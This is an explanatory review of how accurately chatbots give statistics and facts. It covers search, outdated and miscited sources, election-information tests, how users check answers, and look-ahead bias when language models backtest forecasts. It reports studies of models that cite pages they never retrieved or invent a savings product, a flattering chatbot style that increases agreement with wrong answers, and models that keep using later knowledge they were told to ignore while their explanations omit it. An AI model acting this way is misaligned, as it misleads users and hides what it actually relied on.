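Xie and colleagues, who worked at Apple and Duke University, used 1,188 questions. Half had an answer. The other half had none, because they asked about the future, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary detail, and a model passed by declining or pointing out the problem. The models could search a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025 up to ten times per question. The results for six of the nine models, in per cent, were:

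| Model | Right without search | Right with search | Properly declined without search | Properly declined with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 62.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 | 72.5 | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 49.1 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 | 54.2 | 60.8 | 27.5 |

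Search helped the small models most. Llama-3.2-3B, with only 3 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly with search than any of the nine models did without it. This fits the evidence that recall depends heavily on a model's size, since a model that can read the answer doesn't need to have stored it.

The paper's main warning is that search makes models worse at declining questions they can't answer, but most of that effect comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight models declined an average of 52.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 50.2% with it, a small loss compared with the gain in right answers. It is more worrying that they attempted about half of these questions with or without search.

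The models did worst on questions with a missing detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Across all nine models, the share of such questions they handled properly fell from 27.7% to 22.0% with search. Questions about statistics often lack details too. "What was inflation in June 2023?" doesn't specify a country or a price index, and a search will return figures for several countries and indexes.

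When the team let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, and it kept getting worse at handling unanswerable questions.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may search better. The test also used one well-edited encyclopedia, and most of its questions were about names and simple facts. The benefit of search is less certain for local statistics. In Gao and colleagues' study of US counties, search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%.

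### What goes wrong with a retrieved figure

The most obvious risk is outdated text, because ChatGPT often works from a copy that OpenAI stored earlier instead of the live page. RESONEO found that 13% of the snippets in OpenAI's index lagged more than a month behind the search robot's visits. Of 308 Wikipedia results returned through OpenAI's API, 209 were copies between eight and ninety days old.

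When ChatGPT does open a page, it may still get an outdated version. In RESONEO's tests on its own pages, ChatGPT used a saved copy less than about half an hour old without checking for changes. If the copy was older, ChatGPT still used it, but fetched a new one for the next person who asked. Many statistical agencies keep their latest release at a fixed address and replace the contents every month. If OpenAI treats those pages the same way, the first person to ask after a new release could get the previous month's figure, with a link to a page that shows the new one.

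Web search can also return a figure that has since been revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its second estimate of GDP growth about 30 days after the first, so a month-old stored copy of the first release may be out of date. Fresh copies don't solve this, because news reports about first estimates stay online, such as those from the summer of 2022 about a shrinking US economy.

A chatbot can also attach a correct detail to the wrong heading. When The Washington Post asked Claude for a voter guide for an address in Wyoming, Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. Both were on the ballot, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) does not establish how the mix-up happened. The error has the same form as taking a number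 from the wrong row of the official price table.

Sometimes the page itself is wrong. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same error. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner, who told the reporters he was "just a guy with a laptop," has since corrected the error. Such errors could become more common as chatbots draw on pages that other chatbots helped to write.

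A link to a statistical agency doesn't prove that the chatbot took its figure from the linked page, or even that it read the page. In ChatGPT's fast mode, 85% of the citations RESONEO recorded pointed to addresses the search had not returned. Some came from maps and product cards, which have their own links. Others looked like company home pages that the model had written from memory. In thinking mode, the share was 31%. RESONEO did not check whether the cited pages supported the answers, so these percentages are not error rates.

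### Tests of news and voting answers

Tests of finished products catch all these errors together, along with any from the model's recall. The European Broadcasting Union coordinated a large one in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, appeared in 20%.

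Newer tests focus on the November 2026 US midterms. Voting rules are a fair comparison for figures that change, because a registration deadline depends on the state and year, just as an inflation rate depends on the country and month. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models, adds that the rules can differ even between counties.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports the clearest error rates. The nonprofit commissioned a consultancy to ask seven chatbots and search tools questions taken from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9%, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

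Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's National Public Radio (NPR) story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

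The published results don't separate answers that used search from those that didn't. Over the whole project, the seven products gave about 1.57 million citations in 151,872 answers, or roughly ten per answer, so most answers presumably used search. One product could still have searched much less than the others.

Anthropic told NPR that the testers had collected part of their data through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar, but the comparison was internal, so the reply is hard to assess. Microsoft responded that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That objection applies more to NPR's own attempt to get voting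 recommendations from chatbots than to the questions about deadlines.

The Washington Post's test was harder because it required facts about a particular address. Schaul and Duncan report that the newspaper asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county and checked more than 3,000 replies. The chatbots didn't name a congressional district in 48% of the guides. They named the wrong one in about 11% of all guides, or 22% of those that named a district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes about districts, but only because they usually didn't name one.

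Some mistakes in the guides seem to come from outdated information. Google's AI Mode told a Maryland voter that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Others are harder to explain that way. For example, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026, even though Senate elections follow a fixed six-year cycle.

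Amazon told the Post that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Google pointed to systems that check claims against trusted data, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them. Showing sources helps only if users check them, and in the Georgia case the source contained the same error.

Other tests have produced higher error rates, partly because they count different things. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer with one wrong detail fails by that standard, even if its main point is right. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*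 (2026) reports that Anthropic asked to see the data. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, describes a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were "incomplete or outdated". An incomplete answer can still be accurate, so that figure isn't comparable with the 13.9% either.

The States United Democracy Center, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, calls the accuracy of recent responses a key improvement, but criticises the products for leaving things out and relying on crowdsourced websites. Such tests can go out of date quickly. The organisation's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that around 2 February 2026, while the study was still running, Google began to replace some written answers with plain lists of links, especially for questions about elections.

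### Connecting a chatbot to a database

Many of these errors arise because web pages are a poor way to deliver a number. A statistical database stores each value with its place, date and unit, so a chatbot that can query one directly doesn't have to find the right page or read a table from a fragment of text.

Google's DataGemma, released in September 2024, was an early attempt. It connected small language models to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics from bodies such as the World Bank and national census offices. In the first of two designs, the model added a database query next to each statistic in its answer, and software then looked up the official value. In Google's tests, this raised the share of correct figures from 5–17% to about 58%.

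In the second design, the model first wrote the queries, software fetched the matching tables, and a larger model used them to write the answer. The larger model almost always copied the numbers correctly, but the database returned relevant statistics for only about a quarter of the test questions. The main weakness was now matching an ordinary question to one of a huge number of stored series, rather than recalling the number. These results come from small 2024 models, and a current model would probably write better queries.

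Since then, connections like this have become normal in chatbots. Google opened Data Commons to other companies' AI systems in 2025. For the 2026 elections, OpenAI and Anthropic announced partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. Anthropic said its version brings state-specific information into Claude's conversations. The Post still found significant errors in guides from both companies' chatbots. Its test doesn't show whether the connection supplied wrong data, lacked the data or wasn't used. The last is quite possible, because a model has to choose to query a database, just as it has to choose to search.

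A database also can't resolve an ambiguous question. A chatbot connected to BLS data could return any of several exact official figures for inflation in June 2023, depending on which price index it requested. For GDP, most databases return the latest revised value, which is right for a user asking how the economy performed in the second quarter of 2022. A user asking what investors read that summer needs the first published estimate instead.

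## Do people notice wrong figures, and what harm has followed?

A wrong figure does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Many people would notice if a chatbot named Charles Dickens as the author of *Hamlet*, but wrong figures are harder to spot. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for verifying numbers in chatbot answers, gives the hypothetical example of a model that puts economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 at 6%, when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. The wrong figure has the right unit and a believable size, so a reader would need to know the answer already to reject it.

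Readers also cannot tell from the wording whether the model recalled the figure or retrieved it, and an answer that names the right source can still contain the wrong number.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge a chatbot's answers without looking them up. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

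Participants could also overrule the model on multiple-choice questions, but they agreed with it in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

The models are old and many of the questions came from difficult exams, so people would probably do better on subjects they know. Watching for errors may not help much, though. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some errors in fluent answers even though they knew the purpose of the experiment.

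### What makes an answer convincing

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. They compared explanations of roughly 65 to 115 words with a bare answer of about nine words. This matters for figures because a paragraph can describe falling energy prices in June 2023 accurately and still give the wrong inflation rate.

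Participants trusted answers that began "I am not sure" much less than those that began "I am sure". When the team kept only the ratings where this wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not choose more right answers themselves. They apparently recognised a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. A person who can look the figure up could make more use of such a warning.

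Confidence labels are a simpler option, but people interpret them differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked.

The team then showed 5,151 US adults an example chatbot answer to a gardening, maths or medical question. Some saw a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a list of sources, and others saw no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people rated its accuracy, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether a label would stop someone using a wrong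 figure.

A label is also unreliable if the estimate behind it is wrong. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of many older figures that it could pick correctly from a list, so warnings based on these disclaimers would often be false alarms.

People trust a chatbot's answers more when they come with links, even irrelevant ones. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in the replies, which had no links, one link or five. Links taken at random from other people's questions raised trust, though less than relevant links did. Five links raised it no more than one. The researchers found the relevant links by searching Google after ChatGPT had answered, so ChatGPT had not used any of those pages.

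None of these experiments varied the precision of a number. People may find "3.4%" more believable than "about 3%", because a decimal suggests that someone looked it up, but this is a guess.

### How often people check

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 14 always and 39 never, most often by looking for more information online. About four in five reported receiving a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, which includes only the errors they recognised.

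Records of what people do suggest that checking is less common. In the experiment with links, participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included them. Even holding the mouse over a link to see its address counted as checking.

The best-known browsing data concern the AI summaries above Google's search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 US adults through March 2025 and recorded what they did after each search:

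| Next action | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Differences between the two groups of searches could explain part of the gap. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who asks a question may need only a sentence in reply, unlike someone who types a website's name to go there.

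In a later analysis of the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. The gap in clicks remained but was smaller for longer searches. Summaries were also less strongly linked to ending the session when the search was a question.

An experiment has since confirmed that summaries reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States and used a browser extension to hide the summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by those who couldn't. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports a revised estimate of 39.8%. Hiding the summaries made no measurable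 difference to how satisfied people were or how easily they felt they found information.

Fewer clicks don't prove that people trust summaries too much. If the summary is right, a reader loses nothing by stopping there. People can also compare it with the text under the ordinary results without clicking. And people who see no summary may have to open a page just to get an answer, so a click often doesn't mean that someone is checking a fact. To show misplaced trust, a study would have to record whether the summary was wrong and whether the reader believed it, and neither study did.

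In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly, in a random arrangement. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and could search the web freely, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two participants opened web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Participants were no more likely to look beyond AI tools when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those with more trust in chatbots checked less. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links in the chatbot's answers.

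The odds of a right final answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot had been right. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict. The hardest question was in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer is 2009, in France, but many pages give 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access. Someone who checks a GDP growth rate can have the same problem, since both first and revised figures are online.

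Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI tool, because participants who used other AI tools were more accurate. But individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the kind of people who use several tools rather than from the tools.

A version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

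### Whether people learn from mistakes

People can learn to distrust an unreliable chatbot if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions with two options each, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For some participants the chatbot argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong one. The table shows how often it then persuaded them:

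| | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. People started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The questions were about physics, probability and logic, and many participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to figures. But people who ask chatbots for figures surely lack feedback too. Someone who reads that inflation was 3.4% in June 2023 will probably never learn that it was 3.0%. Someone given a wrong deadline may find out, but only after the deadline has passed.

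Browsing records fit the idea that people check less as they get used to a chatbot, though they don't prove it. The study by Padilla and co-authors mentioned earlier found that searching didn't change for about five months after people took up a chatbot, then fell by 21.7%. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, the researchers interpret the delay as a period in which users learned what the chatbot did well. The data, from 2022 and 2023, don't show whether users had learned this correctly. Gholami and colleagues may have found no clear fall because they followed users for only twelve weeks.

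### Chatbot users and search users

Wrong figures also reach people who don't use chatbots. The Washington Times misreported a monthly price rise in 2023, and anyone who found its article through Google would have read the error. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching the web to judge news stories made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading stories as true.

AI summaries may even lead to better sources than the search results below them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected results for 55,393 popular searches in spring 2026. The websites the summaries cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results.

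Direct comparisons mostly find that chatbot users are about as accurate as search users and need less effort. In research that Yazan and colleagues review, people did 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ordinary search engine. They performed equally well with both, but with the chatbot they took less time, clicked less and felt more successful. In another experiment, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users without making worse choices.

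Equal averages can hide a difference in which questions people get wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who checked claims with ChatGPT's explanations and people who read passages from Wikipedia. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse when the explanation was wrong. An invented example shows how both can be true:

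| 100 questions | Chatbot users right | Search users right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the chatbot gets right | 76 | 64 |
| 20 that the chatbot gets wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

Chatbots are most dangerous on the questions they tend to get wrong, such as those about small companies or local statistics. Medical questions may be another weak area. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with access to an AI checked less and answered fewer medical questions correctly than people without one.

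Research comparing chatbots with human advisers is less developed. Jones and colleagues found that people followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human's advice 65% of the time, but the human advisers were other participants in the study. An accountant or a doctor might be more persuasive and more often right.

### From wrong answers to losses

Much of the evidence on money questions comes from testers. In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools for *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. One question asked how to invest an annual allowance of £25,000 in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, so someone who followed it could have paid in £5,000 too much and broken tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, according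 to Which?'s fuller account. Meta AI got both the timings and the amounts wrong when asked about compensation for delayed flights.

In 2026, Which? put 15 money questions to the free versions of five tools. Copilot quoted inaccurate savings rates, and ChatGPT made up a savings product. Copilot and Google's AI summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Graders scored whole answers, so a score of 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the figures were wrong.

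Google objected, fairly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI replied that its own tests, with search switched on, gave different results. That may be true, but a user who lets ChatGPT decide whether to search can't be sure that it will.

In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, 17% said they rely on AI for financial advice. Among those who search with AI, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. But neither test included evidence of anyone acting on a wrong figure, or measured any loss. Which? also didn't put the questions to human advisers or to people using a search engine, so the scores don't show whether they would have done better than the chatbots.

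Small losses would be hard to trace. Someone who moves £10,000 into an account that pays half a percentage point less than the best one loses £50 a year, and may never find out. Someone who does find out may not remember where the figure came from. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots' errors cost people little.

In health, a wrong number could do more damage. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a text with an altered drug dose, and the model sometimes replaced the dose with a different one. This too is an error that researchers found, and it did not injure a patient.

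People who rely on a wrong figure from a chatbot may have to bear the loss themselves, even when the chatbot is part of an official public service. Which? examined a chatbot in a public-services app and considered what would happen if a taxpayer followed its wrong advice. The UK tax authority can take into account that its advice misled someone, but it considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional. Because the app has repeated reminders to check official guidance, Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to get a fine overturned. According to Which?, people who get inaccurate advice from an AI company's chatbot can't yet claim compensation from the company either, though a review for the UK's financial regulator has discussed the idea.

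## Why does recall of past figures mislead forecasters?

Economists test a forecasting method by running it on past data, which is called backtesting. To test a statistical model of US growth, for example, they fit it to the data available in March 2015, compare its forecast for the next quarter with what happened, then move forward a quarter and repeat. At each step, the method uses only figures that existed at the time.

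Testing forecasts on past dates doesn't work for an ordinary language model, because its developer trains it on text from all periods at once. Suppose someone in 2026 asks a model to assume that it is March 2015 and forecast growth for the second quarter. The model may have retained the official figure, which came out that July, so an accurate answer could be recall rather than a forecast. *Look-ahead bias* is the use of later information in a forecast presented as if it were made at an earlier date.

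The bias also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of classifying the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might classify it as optimistic, while a model whose training text covers the 2008 crisis might classify it as negative, even though the article contains nothing from after 2007. The researchers suggest asking whether knowing what happened next would change an analyst's answer. If it wouldn't, as when extracting a company's name from a document, the task is usually safe.

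### Why accuracy on past dates proves little

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model would have forecast in March 2015 if its training text had ended then. The researcher can only observe the forecast of a model that was also trained on later text and instructed to use nothing from after March 2015.

If the answer is right, the model may have followed the instruction and forecast well, or it may have recalled the outcome. If the answer is wrong, the model may have forecast badly, or it may have known the outcome and given the answer a forecaster of the time would plausibly have given. Either way, the answer doesn't show what the model would have forecast without knowing the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a formal version of this and conclude that forecasting skill is "non-identified" in such tests. The same applies to a model trained further to forget later events, since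 it may only have learned not to reveal them.

The proof is about what a model's answers alone can establish. It doesn't show that recall explains much of any particular result, and other evidence, such as the model's accuracy after its cutoff, can still help settle the question.

### Telling a model to ignore later years

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked it for US GDP growth in each quarter. They counted how often its answer fell on the same side of 2.5% as the actual growth rate. It was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. In their separate recall test, it was right for 40% of quarters after its true cutoff.

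That 40% rests on only six quarters. It can't even be a share of six, so it is probably two right answers out of five. The 98% depends on where the instruction appeared. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions to a model, and the user's message holds the question:

| Where the instruction appeared | Later quarters answered | On the right side of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 of 51 | 98% |
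| User's message only | 18 of 50 | 67% |
| Both | 13 of 51 | 69% |

The instruction changed GPT-4o's answers when it was in the user's message, mostly by making the model decline to answer. By the argument above, nobody can tell from those answers whether the model stopped using later information or only appeared to.

In a larger test, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, up to 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 had been settled before all the models' cutoffs and 276 after them. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

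The later questions could have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of 2024, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on later questions. This supports recall as the explanation, but it is one comparison of two models.

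Reading a model's explanation is not a reliable check either. About 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the assumed date, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length, even though their explanations mentioned later information slightly less often.

Some researchers instead remove names and dates from a document before giving it to a model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by small companies. Removing names and dates worked better on single headlines, where GPT-4o identified even the largest companies only 7.5% of the time.

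### Fake dates

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, tested whether models follow an instruction to ignore later knowledge. In *Fake Date Tests*, they wrote pairs of prompts with the same statistics, such as an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. Both prompts tell the model not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. One gives today's date as 15 May 2005, when the statistics were real, and the other as 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would have only the statistics and general economics to go on, so its forecasts should be about the same for both dates. Comparing them tests the model without requiring researchers to know what it would have forecast in the past.

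The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each prompt, using statistics from 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were leading open models in 2025, all failed. Given the statistics for November 2008, all three forecast lower interest rates, inflation and growth when the prompt used the real date than when it used a fake one. Their explanations mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession when the date was real, but put more weight on the risk of inflation when it was fake.

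Failing this test suggests that a model didn't follow the instruction, but not that it used the outcome. Kimi-K2's replies often mentioned events between 2005 and November 2008, such as interest rate cuts, which any forecaster in November 2008 would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev call the effect of such background knowledge *context bias*. Because of this bias, a backtest overstates the model's accuracy, since the model will have less background when it forecasts the real future.

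Their second test therefore allows knowledge up to the real forecast date. The models failed this test too, and either bias could explain why. In one reply dated August 2008, though, Qwen3 justified its inflation forecast by citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model might also react to the year 2030 itself. When the economists compared different future dates with one another, the forecasts usually differed much less, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a model is unbiased, because later information could affect both sets of forecasts equally.

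### Inflation forecasts in real time

Researchers can avoid these problems by collecting real forecasts and waiting for the outcome. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed working paper, asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025 for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve. In October 2025 they gave it nearly the same prompt with assumed dates from January 2019 to April 2024. The table compares its estimates for the current month with those of the Cleveland Fed:

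| Forecasts | GPT-4 Turbo's mean squared error, relative to the Cleveland Fed's | GPT-4 Turbo wrong on direction | Cleveland Fed wrong on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, up to April 2023 (cutoff) | 2.2 times | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated, May 2023 to April 2024 | 12.8 times | 67% | 8% |
| Real time, May 2024 to June 2025 | 7.3 times | 54% | 15% |

The real forecasts for later months were also stale. They started from about the same level and followed nearly parallel paths, regardless of the month.

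Some simulated forecasts look very much like recall. When the assumed date was in May 2021, 17.5% of the forecasts put inflation a year later at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, but it was 8.53% in May 2022.

Look-ahead bias probably isn't the only reason for the decline. GPT-4 Turbo had no web access, so in real time it also lacked recent economic data, which is the context bias described above. Adding search results to the prompt made the forecasts move more but not reliably closer to the truth. In absolute terms, the real-time estimates were more accurate than the simulated ones from before the cutoff, with a root mean square error of 0.28 percentage points against 0.47. But inflation was much calmer by then and so easier to forecast, and the Cleveland Fed's errors shrank far more.

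### Why rough recall is no protection

A model that recalls past figures badly can still do misleadingly well in a backtest, because the future is hard to predict and even a rough memory of the outcome can beat a genuine forecast. Always answering with the long-run average misses quarterly GDP growth by about 1.9 percentage points, so a model that recalled growth with an average error of one point would appear to forecast almost twice as well. Many forecasts need only the direction of change, which GPT-4o usually recalled correctly for monthly job growth, even though its figures were often far off.

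Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested recall of direction alone. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99% for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318%, a day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Across the sample before the cutoff, the model's answers predicted returns better than chance, although the prompts contained neither prices nor news.

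The team then had the model forecast the next day's return from headlines. The forecasts were more accurate for the companies and days where the model had seemed to recall a direction. A one-point rise in the forecast signal went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation stronger, this effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. The link between recall and accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the cutoff. This is limited confirmation, because the model answered "unknown" for nearly all of 2024, which left little variation to test.

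It is harder to show that recall improves forecasts of the whole economy. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave seven open models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. The models rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one 66% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But small models whose training text ended before most of those quarters reached up to 64%, apparently from general associations with dates and eras, so a score slightly above 50% is not evidence of recall.

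The team also had the models read the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, and used their readings to estimate current GDP growth. The error was at most 3.4% lower than with models that couldn't have retained the outcome. The test covered only 50 quarters, so it could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% or more. The models had retained which years were strong, but it is still unclear whether that improved the estimates.

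A model can also recall an outcome correctly but get the details wrong. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, describe a model that correctly recalled an actress winning an Emmy but misdated the ceremony by a week. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 questions that closed on the prediction market Polymarket in 2023 or 2024. A model's probabilities were least accurate when it had recalled the wrong outcome for similar questions. If it had recalled those outcomes correctly, errors in the details made no measurable difference to accuracy.

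The three authors conclude that false memories harm forecasts more than gaps in memory do. For the closed questions, the result is hardly evidence about forecasting, because the prompt told the models to use any memory of the outcome. For the open questions, they compared each model's probability with the market price instead of the outcome. Models with better recall of similar past questions were somewhat closer to the price, but a model that disagreed with the market may have been right.

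### Keeping the outcome out of the test

The simplest remedy is to test a model only on periods after its cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this test should be the main result of a study rather than a brief check at the end, because a small sample isn't enough to distinguish skill from recall. But by the usual statistical standards, it takes about 85 quarters, or 21 years, to show that a model is right about the direction of growth 65% of the time rather than 50%. Newer models have fewer usable quarters, and their cutoffs may be uncertain. According to Alam and colleagues, OpenAI gave April 2023 as GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff when it announced the model, but later gave December 2023 in its documentation.

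Researchers can also train models only on text from before a fixed date. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models that can answer questions in a chat. Training this way removes look-ahead bias if the training texts are dated correctly, but training a separate model for each year is expensive, so the models are small. He, Lv and colleagues therefore describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound. The largest model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters, and its general abilities approach those of Meta's LLaMA-7B from 2023.

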